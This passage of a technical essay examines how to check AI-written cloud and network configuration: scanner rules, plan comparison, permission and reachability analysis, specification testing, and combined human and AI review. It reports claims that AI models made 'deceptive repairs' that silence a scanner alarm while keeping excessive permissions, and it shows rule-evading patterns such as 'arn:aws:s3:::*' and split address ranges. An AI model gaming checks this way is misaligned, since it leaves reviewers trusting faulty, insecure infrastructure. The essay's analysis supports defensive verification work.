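Ten of 14 is 71 percent, which would be alarming if the estimate were reliable. Nine of the ten involved the same rule, CKV2_AWS_11. According to Alsaid and colleagues, this rule fails when a permission policy uses an asterisk to cover every resource. The models supposedly moved the asterisk to where Checkov no longer detected it, so the excessive permission remained.

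Checkov's own index describes CKV2_AWS_11 differently, as "Ensure VPC flow logging is enabled in all VPCs". A VPC is a private network within AWS, and flow logs record its traffic. The rules about asterisks in permission policies are instead CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356. Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, documents the matching rule, APPSEC2_AWS_11, in *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* and rates its severity as low.

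The researchers may have written down the wrong number for real cases of excessive permission, or the nine findings may have concerned missing flow logs. Palo Alto Networks' correction adds a flow log that refers to an AWS role, and a model might have to create that role and give it permission to write logs. If the model used an asterisk in that permission, the repair would have fixed the missing logs but added a different fault. This second possibility is a guess, but it would explain why nine of the ten repairs raised new findings, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as related to policies. It doesn't fit their statement that the original files already contained the excessive permissions. Someone with the archived repairs could check which explanation is right by reading the nine files.

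The new findings also cast doubt on Alsaid and colleagues' claim that the deceptive repairs passed all five checks, because a repair that raises a new finding can't pass a full scan. A pipeline that compared scans from before and after each repair would have flagged nine of the ten.

The results for the other two models don't resolve the doubt. Nine of GPT-4o's repairs were judged deceptive, and 80.0 percent of these are said to have raised new findings, but no whole number out of nine gives 80.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures have the same problem, with eight repairs judged deceptive and a reported rate of 85.7 percent.

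The pattern also did not appear in the larger group of GitHub modules. That group had 31 repairs, the same as the number of extra modules that could be planned because of the added support. If these are the same modules, ten of 45 repairs, or 22 percent, were judged deceptive, before any allowance for the disputed rule. The 71 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often AI repairs silence an alarm without fixing the fault.

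Alsaid and colleagues cite an earlier GPT-4 system by Low and colleagues that cleared 84.7 percent of Checkov's alarms, but about a fifth of its apparent successes failed schema validation or did not address the actual fault. Validation would catch some of these, so fewer than a fifth would reach a reviewer as plausible but wrong.

It is easy to write such a repair by hand. Suppose a scanner rule rejects a bare asterisk as the resource in a permission to read stored files:

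```
# Before: the rule fails
actions   = ["s3:GetObject"]
resources = ["*"]

# After: the rule passes
actions   = ["s3:GetObject"]
resources = ["arn:aws:s3:::*"]
```

The new value looks more specific, but it matches every file in every storage bucket, which is everything this action could apply to, so the permission hasn't changed. Alsaid and colleagues propose a short program that searches the plan for leftover asterisks, but it too tests only for a bare asterisk and would accept this repair.

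### What comparing plans adds

A new finding after a repair is a useful warning, but it doesn't always mean the repair was bad. Of the main model's 54 repairs that the judges called real fixes, 16 (30 percent) introduced at least one new finding. A team that held back every repair with a new finding would delay many that had removed the original fault, although some of the new findings may also have been worth fixing.

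Comparing plans reveals changes for which the scanner has no rule. Terraform can export a plan as structured data, so a program can list every setting that differs between the plans from before and after a repair. If a repair encrypted a disk but also removed the machines' public addresses, the comparison would show both changes:

```
root_block_device.encrypted    (none) -> true
associate_public_ip_address    true   -> false
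```

The finding was about encryption, so a program could stop the repair and ask about the second line. The same comparison would reveal a deleted resource, but not the missing first line, because a protection that nobody added doesn't show up as a difference between the plans. The scanner's rule catches that omission.

In *TerraProbe*, a repair passed the comparison stage if both plans existed, and people then had to decide what the differences meant. For a repair, a team can automate part of this decision by allowing changes only to settings related to the finding. That's harder when an engineer asks for new behaviour, because many settings should change. For a new service, there is no earlier plan to compare with.

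Plans also leave out values, such as identifiers, that the provider assigns only when it creates a resource. Jouini corrected intent rules in the original benchmark that wrongly rejected files because such values were unknown. A rule that accepts unknown values avoids these false alarms but can miss a fault.

### What permission and reachability analysis can prove

A scanner rule usually tests how a setting is written, which is why `arn:aws:s3:::*` can pass where `*` fails. Permission analysis works out which requests a policy would allow. In AWS, a request needs a statement that allows it, and any statement that denies it takes precedence. For a single policy, the set of permitted requests is therefore:

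permitted = (everything some statement allows) − (everything some statement denies)

An analysis tool turns the policy into a logical formula and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to find any request that meets a given condition. For example, the tool could check a repair that should have narrowed access by testing whether the new policy still permits reading a file outside one named bucket. If it does, the solver returns an example of such a request. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

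This can correct a scanner's errors in both directions. The next policy contains a bare asterisk, but the second statement denies the action everywhere outside AWS's Oregon region:

```
statement {
  actions   = ["bedrock:Invoke*"]
  resources = ["*"]
}
statement {
  effect        = "Deny"
  actions       = ["bedrock:Invoke*"]
  not_resources = ["arn:aws:bedrock:us-west-2:*:*"]
}
```

A rule against asterisks may flag the first statement, but permission analysis would find that the statements together permit the action only in Oregon. If a model left out the second statement, the analysis could produce a counterexample: a request to another region that the policy allows.

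Some tools, such as AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, can compare two access policies and check whether the new one permits anything the old one did not. This check suits repairs and cleanup, which should rarely need new access. The old policy serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate list of forbidden requests. The check is less useful when the engineer asked for more access, because the tool would report the requested permission along with any excess.

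Reachability analysis does the same for networks. Whether one machine can connect to another depends on several resources together, including routes, gateways and the firewall rules at each end. A scanner rule may reject a firewall rule that admits the whole internet, written `0.0.0.0/0`, but accept this one:

```
cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/1", "128.0.0.0/1"]
```

The ranges `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1` each cover half of all IPv4 addresses, so together they admit the same addresses as `0.0.0.0/0`. A tool that calculates the combined set would report that the machine is open to the internet if a route connects the two. Without a route, it would report that the machine can't be reached from outside, even if the firewall rule allows `0.0.0.0/0` and a scanner flags it.

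Only the application servers should reach the database, so a tool could check whether any address outside `10.0.4.0/24` can connect on port 5432. The faulty rule admits `10.0.0.0/16`, which includes 65,280 addresses that should be refused. The analysis would cover all of them without sending any traffic, and could report one as evidence.

It is unclear how many errors these tools would catch in AI-written files. Alsaid and colleagues recommend permission analysis but did not run it, and instead judged permissions by reading the policies. Their claim that a simulator would have caught all nine disputed cases relies on the same doubtful description of the rule. Jouini's results suggest that permission analysis is worth trying. Even with documentation and retries, GPT-4o passed only 56 percent of the 25 tasks involving AWS's permission service, compared with 83 to 100 percent for the six other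 services that Jouini lists. But validation or planning may already have caught many of those failures.

A proof also covers only the configuration given to the tool. A file may grant access that a company-wide policy blocks, or attach a role that gains further permissions from a file in another repository. AWS's Reachability Analyzer works on existing networks, so checking a network before deployment requires a test copy or a tool that can analyze the plan. Neither kind of analysis detects a missing backup schedule or a health check that starts too early.

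What an engineer asks the tool to check matters as much as the method it uses. If the engineer checks only whether anything outside the application servers can reach the database, a rule that blocks every connection will pass, even though it stops the application from working. To catch that error, the engineer also has to check whether every application server can still connect.

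## Asking people to confirm behaviour instead of reading text

A tool can prove that only certain machines can reach a database, but a person has to say which machines those should be. Some researchers therefore propose that reviewers judge examples of what a change does, while software checks that the text produces that behaviour. A reviewer who can't tell whether `10.0.0.0/16` is too wide may know at once whether a test machine should be able to reach the customer database.

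### Approving example tests before judging code

TiCoder, a research tool, applies this idea to programs. A programmer describes a function in words, and a language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks the programmer whether its expected output is right. It then discards the candidates that contradict the answer.

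TiCoder ranks tests by how evenly they split the candidate programs into those that pass and those that fail. A test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If five of ten candidates pass, the test scores 5/5 = 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. If nine pass, it scores 1/9 ≈ 0.11, and the more likely answer eliminates only one. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, often chose simple tests that wrong programs also passed.

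Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example for a function that finds the elements two lists share:

```
common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) == [2,2]
```

A programmer who wants no duplicates will answer no. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues used a similar function in their hardest task, where few participants noticed that the assertion was wrong. Their participants had to work out the consequences of a general rule, while TiCoder users judge one concrete result. The two studies used different people and code, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the concrete example helps.

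Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the method with 15 programmers, most of them doctoral students. Each participant did three short Python tasks with a limit of 15 minutes per task. Every task had five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to say whether any of the programs they saw was correct, and if so which one. They used a different assistant for each task:

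| Assistant | First step | Correct judgments | Workload (0 to 100) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | None | 40% | 45.5 | 328 s |
| Approve or reject | Say whether two AI-written tests are right | 84% | 28.0 | 284 s |
| Supply the output | Give the expected output for two test inputs | 64% | 29.5 | 254 s |

Both versions with tests significantly reduced participants' self-rated workload, but only the approve-or-reject version significantly improved accuracy. The differences in time could be due to chance. The average accuracies appear to correspond to 6 correct judgments out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

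Having fewer programs to choose from can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. Answering the tests correctly ruled out one or two of the five programs, which would raise a random guesser's accuracy from 20 percent to between 25 and 33 percent. The tests also seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, participants struggled to understand what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they thought of an example themselves.

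The design favoured TiCoder in one respect, because the researchers knew which programs were wrong and chose tests that each exposed one or two of them. Participants still had to read the remaining programs, at least two of which were wrong. The study is therefore good evidence for confirming behaviour before reading the code, but it did not test whether confirming behaviour can replace reading.

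People also made mistakes about behaviour. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from zero. Everyone who saw a test in which `[1,2,4,6]` should give 0 correctly approved it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the AI had proposed it. TiCoder discards every correct program after a wrong answer, so the researchers recommend letting people skip a question when they are unsure.

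### Router configuration with a verifier in the loop

TiCoder has to run the candidate programs, which is rarely practical for cloud resources. But for networks, tools such as Batfish can calculate from the configuration how routers would behave. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), Mondal, Tang and colleagues used such verifiers to correct GPT-4's work. A simple script turned each error into a prompt, and a person stepped in only when GPT-4 could not fix the error.

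In the first task, GPT-4 translated a router's configuration from Cisco's format into Juniper's. Batfish checked the syntax, and a second program, Campion, looked for differences in behaviour. A typical prompt to GPT-4 described a route (an announcement routers use to decide where to send traffic) to a certain range of addresses that the original accepted but the translation rejected. In the second task, GPT-4 configured a network of seven routers so that its internet providers could not send traffic to each other through it.

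| Task | Automatic prompts | Human prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate one router's configuration | 20 | 2 | 10 to 1 |
| Configure seven routers | 12 | 2 | 6 to 1 |

Both tasks ended with configurations that passed the verifiers. But the ratio of automatic to human prompts doesn't measure the human effort saved, because one difficult human prompt can take longer than ten automatic ones. It also leaves out the researchers' work in deciding what each router had to do, which they did first because GPT-4 kept switching between wrong strategies when given only the goal for the whole network. Each task is a single example, and the researchers pasted the automatic prompts into ChatGPT by hand because they had no access to GPT-4's API.

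In both tasks, the person writing the prompts had to know the configuration language well, and the prompts did not settle questions of intent. In the translation, Campion found that the new configuration passed on routes that the original did not. GPT-4 usually changed nothing when told this, but fixed the problem when a person told it which condition to add. In the second task, according to the researchers, a filter rejected only routes that had all four labels, when it should have rejected routes with any of them. Batfish supplied a counterexample, but GPT-4 needed a person to explain how to restructure the filter.

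Current models would probably need less of this help. The work left for people would be to say what the network should do. In the translation task, the original configuration had already specified this.

### Choosing between two behaviours

A request can be ambiguous even when the model writes every line correctly. Many firewalls and routers apply the first rule that matches, so a new rule's effect depends on its position in the list. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) identifies overlapping rules and unstated priorities as the most common sources of ambiguity in such requests.

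*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, a prototype that asks the operator what should happen when a new rule conflicts with an existing one. In the paper's example, the operator wants to accept certain routes and give them a priority value of 55, but an existing rule rejects some of the same routes. Clarify finds one of these routes and shows the operator that it would be accepted with the value 55 if the new rule came first, or rejected if the new rule came last. The operator chooses an outcome, and Clarify places the rule accordingly.

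When there are more possible positions, the proposed method first asks about the middle overlapping rule and uses the answer to eliminate half of them. A new rule that overlaps 20 others has 21 possible positions relative to them, so five answers are enough. But one wrong answer puts the rule in the wrong place.

Such overlaps are common. Of 237 firewall rule lists in a large cloud provider's network, 69 had at least one pair of overlapping rules with opposite actions, and 48 had more than 20 such pairs. On a university campus, 37.7 percent of 11,088 lists had such conflicts. The figure falls to 18.6 percent without the simple cases where one rule covers everything another does, such as a general ban with one exception.

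There is little evidence that Clarify helps people. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues did not test the prototype with network operators. On a small invented network, GPT-4 wrote every new rule correctly, and the user answered 17 questions across three routers. The prototype could place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list.

*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 300 deliberately vague Terraform requests, such as "Our database is getting slow for users in other regions". The model writes ten possible designs. Software then compares their resources, connections and settings, turns the most informative difference into a yes-or-no question, and discards the designs that don't fit the answer.

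They scored the final design against a reference that the model never saw, with 100 meaning an exact match. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 after five questions:

| How the model chose its questions | Resources and connections | Exact resources and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote them directly | 53.2 | 26.4 |
| Wrote several and picked the best | 57.7 | 30.1 |
| Derived them from differences between designs | 64.7 | 32.3 |

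The questions helped, but the designs still differed greatly from the references. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, and a cloud design involves many more decisions. Some of the remaining differences may be harmless, since the scoring required one particular design. About 90 percent of the designs, once converted to Terraform, passed validation and planning on the first attempt, whichever method produced them.

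Another language model simulated the user and could see the reference, so it had the answer to every question. Real engineers may be unsure or misunderstand. The method is also limited to questions about where the designs differ, so if all ten leave the database open to the same machines, the user won't be asked whether that is right.

*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) examines another way to choose questions, using signs of a model's uncertainty to find risky configurations and the ambiguous part of a request. This method could also miss an omission if the model shows little uncertainty.

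### A firewall change as text and as connections

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to let the reporting server, `10.0.12.20`, connect to the database. The server shares a network section with test machines and contractors' computers, and an existing rule, number 100, blocks that whole section from the database. The AI system adds this rule (the example is invented):

```
resource "aws_network_acl_rule" "reporting" {
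  network_acl_id = aws_network_acl.database.id
  rule_number    = 90
  rule_action    = "allow"
  protocol       = "tcp"
  cidr_block     = "10.0.12.0/24"
  from_port      = 5432
  to_port        = 5432
}
```

The name, port and action are all correct. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know that `/24` covers 256 addresses, which other machines are in that range, and that AWS applies lower-numbered rules first. The diff doesn't show rule 100 because the change doesn't modify it.

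A reachability tool could compare the network before and after the change and list the new connections. Assuming that no other rule blocks them, the list would be:

| From | To database, before | To database, after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting server | Blocked | Allowed |
| 14 test machines | Blocked | Allowed |
| 3 contractors' computers | Blocked | Allowed |
| Unused addresses in the same range | Blocked | Allowed |

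The engineer asked only for the first row. A reviewer can now see the error without knowing about address ranges or rule order. Replacing the range with `10.0.12.20/32`, which covers one address, fixes it. The last row matters because any machine that later receives one of those addresses would also gain access.

The list should also include connections that the change blocks and requested connections that still don't work. If the AI system had numbered the rule 110, rule 100 would still apply first and the list would show no new connections. A reviewer might take the empty list to mean that the change was safe, even though the reporting server still couldn't connect.

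If the list of behaviours to confirm is long, reviewers could again have too much to read. A change that opens 50 services to 200 machines allows 10,000 connections. Software can group them, but a label such as "internal machines" could hide the fact that the group includes contractors' computers. The software could instead ask about a few unexpected examples, as TiCoder does: "Should test machine 10.0.12.31 be able to connect to the database?" The team could keep the answer as an automatic check for later changes, much as it can keep TiCoder's approved tests with a program.

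None of the experiments here measured how many errors people find in such a list compared with a diff. The TiCoder results suggest the list would help, but a reviewer would still have to know which machines should have access.

### AI review with and without a specification

An AI reviewer also needs information about intent. Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI system reviewing AI-written code without a specification can only compare the code with its existing knowledge, which may include the same mistakes. He therefore proposes writing the required behaviour as scenarios that a program can test.

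He ran three small experiments, each with five Python functions and one planted bug per function. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, which used familiar programming errors, Claude found all five bugs every time. In the second, the bugs broke rules of a particular field, such as finance or aircraft maintenance. Claude found three of them every time, found a fourth in four of the five reviews, and never found the fifth.

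The third experiment used four AI reviewers and more obscure rules:

| Broken rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
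| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped two numbers, giving jets a reserve of 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Claude missed the error in all five reviews, each time saying that these were the correct rules.

Each experiment used only five functions, so the results show that detection can range from 0 to 100 percent but can't be used to estimate the average for real changes. Repeating a review five times shows whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't add new bugs to the sample. Small clues also affected detection. Amazon Q found the gas-trading bug in all five reviews, but no longer did so after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it.

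The scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them to test for those bugs. A team that writes scenarios before it sees the code would miss some. He also did not compare the same AI reviewers with and without a specification. He came closest by accident in the second experiment, when the functions' descriptions initially stated the rules. He removed them because the models could simply compare the code with the description.

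A written specification doesn't guarantee a reliable AI review either. Zietsman cites Jin and Chen, who found that models often misclassified correct code as violating requirements written in prose. He also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that developers adopted 90.9 percent more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it used specifications written by people. Adoption measures how useful developers found the suggestions, not how many bugs the reviewer detected.

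The important rules for configuration are often private. Newer models may have learned the rules for aircraft fuel, but someone has to give them a company's rules about which servers contractors may use.

### When the specification is wrong

All these methods depend on a specification that correctly states what the engineer wants. Software can check whether a configuration meets the specification, but as Lahiri points out, only the user can say whether the specification is right. If it is wrong, the checks will approve the wrong configuration. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand a formal specification language, warns that the tools have no safeguard against this.

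Asking people to read the specification may not solve the problem. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of formal rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants chose one of three answers to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, and tended to approve rule sets that could lead to a loss. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but translating the rules into English or showing them as a tree made no detectable difference.

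Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for a function that returns the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and prohibited duplicates. But an empty result always meets both conditions, even when the lists share elements. A firewall specification that lists only forbidden connections has the same gap, because a firewall that blocks every connection would satisfy it.

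Lahiri proposes testing the specification before relying on it. It should accept known correct results and reject results that someone has deliberately made wrong. In the firewall example, suppose the specification requires only that the reporting server can connect to the database. It would accept the correct file, but also a copy in which `10.0.12.20/32` has become `10.0.12.0/24`. The specification is therefore incomplete, and adding a requirement that test machines cannot connect would close the gap.

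There is some evidence that such tests work for programs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), AI models wrote specifications for 110 programs. Separate tests showed that some of these specifications were wrong or too weak, even though a verifier had proved that the code met them.

AI authorship alone is not a good reason to reject a specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that AI-written specifications passed its strictest check on 36.0 percent of problems, compared with 30.5 percent for human-written ones. The AI figure combines the best results from several models, so it overstates what a single model can do. People and models tended to succeed on different problems, which suggests that a specification from one could help check the other's.

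But testing can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of. This is a particular danger when the same AI system writes both the configuration and the specification, because it may leave the same thing out of both. In a study by Grynets and colleagues, a model wrote configurations from source code, and they passed a test of each whole application even though network restrictions were missing. A specification written from the same source code would probably omit those restrictions too, so the configurations would still pass when tested against it.

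Grynets and colleagues propose that a person write a short specification of facts that can't be learned from the code, such as which services outsiders may reach and whether the system is for development or production. They derived it from what the model had left out, but did not regenerate the configurations to see whether it helped.

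## How checks and reviewers combine, in numbers

Scanners, AI reviewers and people each miss some wrong changes, and a team that uses more than one of them needs to know how many get past them all. The team can multiply the miss rates of a scanner and human reviewers only if the changes that the scanner misses are no harder than usual for people to catch. In that case, if the scanner misses half of the wrong changes and people miss half, a quarter should get past both.

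### A worked example with two kinds of error

Suppose 50 of a team's changes are wrong. Thirty break a rule that a scanner can check, such as a ban on unencrypted disks. The other 20 are intent errors that no rule covers, such as a firewall change that admits more machines than the engineer asked for. These numbers are illustrative.

| | 30 rule-breaking errors | 20 intent errors | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
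| Scanner catches | 90% | 0% | 54% |
| People catch | 60% | 30% | 48% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts about 12 misses:

50 × 0.46 × 0.52 = 12.0

Counting each kind separately gives 15.2:

(30 × 0.10 × 0.40) + (20 × 1.00 × 0.70) = 1.2 + 14.0 = 15.2

The first figure is too low because the scanner and the people are both weak on intent errors. The second still depends on the assumption that, within each kind of error, people's misses are independent of the scanner's. If people also missed all three rule-breaking errors that the scanner misses, the total would be 17.

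Now suppose people spend less time on faults that the scanner looks for and more on comparing each change with the request, so that they catch 30 percent of the rule-breaking errors and 50 percent of the intent errors. By themselves they catch only 19 of the 50 errors, down from 24, so anyone who measured the reviewers alone would conclude that they had become worse. But fewer errors get past both:

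(30 × 0.10 × 0.70) + (20 × 1.00 × 0.50) = 2.1 + 10.0 = 12.1

It is uncertain how far people can redirect their attention like this. The best evidence comes from *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020), the experiment on existing review comments. In one of its two code changes, a comment pointed out a value that might be missing, a kind of bug that reviewers seldom look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found a second bug of that kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. Those who saw the comment found a different kind of bug somewhat less often (14 of 21, against 14 of 17), but that difference could be due to chance. In the other code change, the comment concerned a bug that reviewers normally look for and had no significant effect. A prompt can therefore direct people to a neglected kind of error, though the experiment was too small to show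 what they miss as a result.

### Whether two methods find the same faults hard

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general result. For every possible fault, they define a method's difficulty as the chance that the method misses it. If two methods, A and B, miss any particular fault independently, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is:

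(average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the worked example it is 0.065, which accounts for the 3.2 extra misses among 50 errors. After people shift their attention it is −0.043, so the scanner and the people together miss fewer errors than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

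Faults that are hard to catch on the first pass are just as hard on a second pass with the same method. The second pass therefore catches fewer faults than multiplying the miss rates would predict, unless every fault is equally hard to catch.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. Signalling work includes translating track plans into machine-readable labels, which resembles writing configuration. Two programs each contained eight seeded faults, taken from faults that researchers had seen at signalling contractors. The results cover 27 computer science students who checked the code and 36 who tested the programs.

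| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, by multiplication | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In the second program, 15 percent of the checkers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers missed another. The combination did better than multiplication predicts because the two methods tended to miss different faults. No student used both methods, so Littlewood and colleagues calculated the last four rows from the separate results for each fault.

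They also tested the worked example's shortcut of sorting faults into two kinds and ignoring differences within each kind. For one code check plus one round of testing across both programs, the shortcut gave a miss rate of 18.8 percent, almost the same as the 18.9 percent from the full data. For two code checks, the shortcut's figure was too low, at 20.7 percent instead of 24.4 percent.

Combining different methods is not always better than repeating one. If half of the faults had been the kind testers were good at finding, two rounds of testing would have missed 19.2 percent of faults and one round of each method 19.4 percent, even though the covariance would still have been negative.

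More recent data on AI systems fit the model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a rule-based filter and an AI judge together missed 1.3 percent of dangerous agent actions, close to the 1.4 percent that multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. Two AI judges together missed 5.2 percent, compared with a predicted 1.1 percent. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers also overlap in the planted errors they detect, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of the six systems tested.

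People and AI reviewers may overlap less in what they catch. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work in a project. Three AI reviewers found 5 to 7 percent of the concerns that someone could check against facts, such as outdated statements, and at most 2.2 percent of those about whether an instruction should exist. Because the collection includes only concerns that people raised, it can't show how many faults the AI reviewers found that people had missed.

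People also find some kinds of error harder to spot than others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project in which reviewers identified a security defect with 374 in which they missed one, and found that the chance of detection depended on the type of defect.

False alarms combine differently, because a correct change is held up if any method flags it. If a scanner flags 5 percent of correct changes and people independently flag 10 percent, the team has to investigate 14.5 percent of correct changes (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). Adding a method can raise this percentage but not lower it, whether or not the method catches any new errors.

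### When people review only some changes

The worked example assumes that the scanner tests every change and that a person reviews every one. If people review only a share r, they catch correspondingly fewer of the 23 errors that get past the scanner. With the original detection rates, the number missed is:

3 × (1 − 0.6r) + 20 × (1 − 0.3r)

| Share reviewed | Missed, original attention | Missed, attention on intent |
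|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| 72% | 17.4 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 17.6 |
| 0% | 23.0 | 23.0 |

A team misses as many errors when its reviewers concentrate on intent and see 72 percent of changes as when they read every change in the original way. If reviewers see 50 percent of changes, which is close to the review rates for agents' infrastructure changes on GitHub, shifting their attention to intent prevents half as many misses as it does with full review.

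### How rare errors affect vigilance

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as people do when they search images for a target. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from everything else (their sensitivity) did not change detectably.

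For a reviewer, this would mean that the detection rate and the false alarm rate fall together. The reviewer described at the start flags 60 percent of wrong changes and 10 percent of correct ones. In the standard statistical model, which assumes normally distributed evidence, a stricter criterion for flagging changes that lowered detection to 40 percent would also lower false alarms to about 4 percent. The reviewer would flag fewer changes, and the team might conclude that the changes had improved.

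Professional searchers showed no detectable advantage over novices. Caruso and colleagues' average effect may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. It may also overstate what happens at work, because people shifted more when they learned after every search whether they had been right, and reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback.

A stricter criterion may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention.

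No published experiment appears to have tested the effect in code or configuration review by varying how rare faults are. A visual search takes seconds, whereas a reviewer may spend minutes on a diff and read it for other reasons too, such as learning what a colleague has built. But the shift depends on what people expect to find, and a reviewer who has just approved 50 correct changes has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

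The effect is hard to reduce. One team tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* instead scattered extra targets throughout the task. In one experiment, people searched for two different letters, and 80 percent of the extra targets were the same letter. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other rose by three percentage points, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared among the extra targets.

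Airports already do something similar. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, notifies screeners when they have spotted one, and records how each screener performs.

### Designing a seeded-error trial

A team can measure its own detection rate in much the same way, by submitting changes with known faults and recording whether reviewers catch them. The faults should resemble the ones reviewers face, so good sources are the team's past incidents, reverted changes and incorrect files its AI system has written.

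The errors used in a trial of reviewers should also be ones that the automated checks miss. In the worked example, people catch 48 percent of all 50 errors. The scanner removes 27 of the rule-breaking errors, leaving 3 of those and 20 intent errors. People catch 7.8 of these 23, or 34 percent. A trial that didn't run the scanner first would give the 48 percent figure.

Each faulty change needs a correct counterpart, so that the team can count false alarms. For the earlier request to let the reporting server `10.0.12.20` connect to the database, the two versions could differ in one line:

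```
cidr_block = "10.0.12.20/32"    # correct: one server
cidr_block = "10.0.12.0/24"     # seeded: 256 addresses
```

Each reviewer would see only one of them, without the explanation. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position in a review affects what people find. The experiment used a change with two unrelated faults so that participants would not concentrate on one. A team can similarly vary the kind of fault and where it appears.

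No seeded fault may reach production. Many pipelines apply a change as soon as someone merges it, so the trial should end when the reviewer approves or rejects the change. Someone outside the review then reveals the fault and closes the pull request. As a backup, the deployment system can refuse to apply any change on a private list. This block must not appear among the checks that reviewers see, or it will reveal which changes are seeded. Reviewers should know that a trial is under way, but not which changes belong to it.

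The team also has to decide in advance what counts as detection. In Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues' *Phish Out of Water* (2026), more than 50,000 Walmart employees received simulated phishing emails. About 17 percent reported the email and 7 percent clicked on it, so at least three quarters did neither. Counting everyone who didn't click as having detected the email would greatly overstate detection. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects a seeded change because of its formatting has not found the fault.

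If another person or an AI system decides whether a comment describes the seeded fault, some of those decisions will be wrong. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) handles this by mixing descriptions of sham faults, which the documents do not contain, with descriptions of the real ones. The corrected detection rate is:

(p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the scored detection rate, s is the share of true detections that the scoring credits, and f is the share of shams it credits. If p is 60 percent, s is 95 percent and f is 10 percent, the corrected rate is 59 percent.

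### How many seeded errors a team needs

For a detection rate near 50 percent, measured to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the number of seeded errors is:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 96

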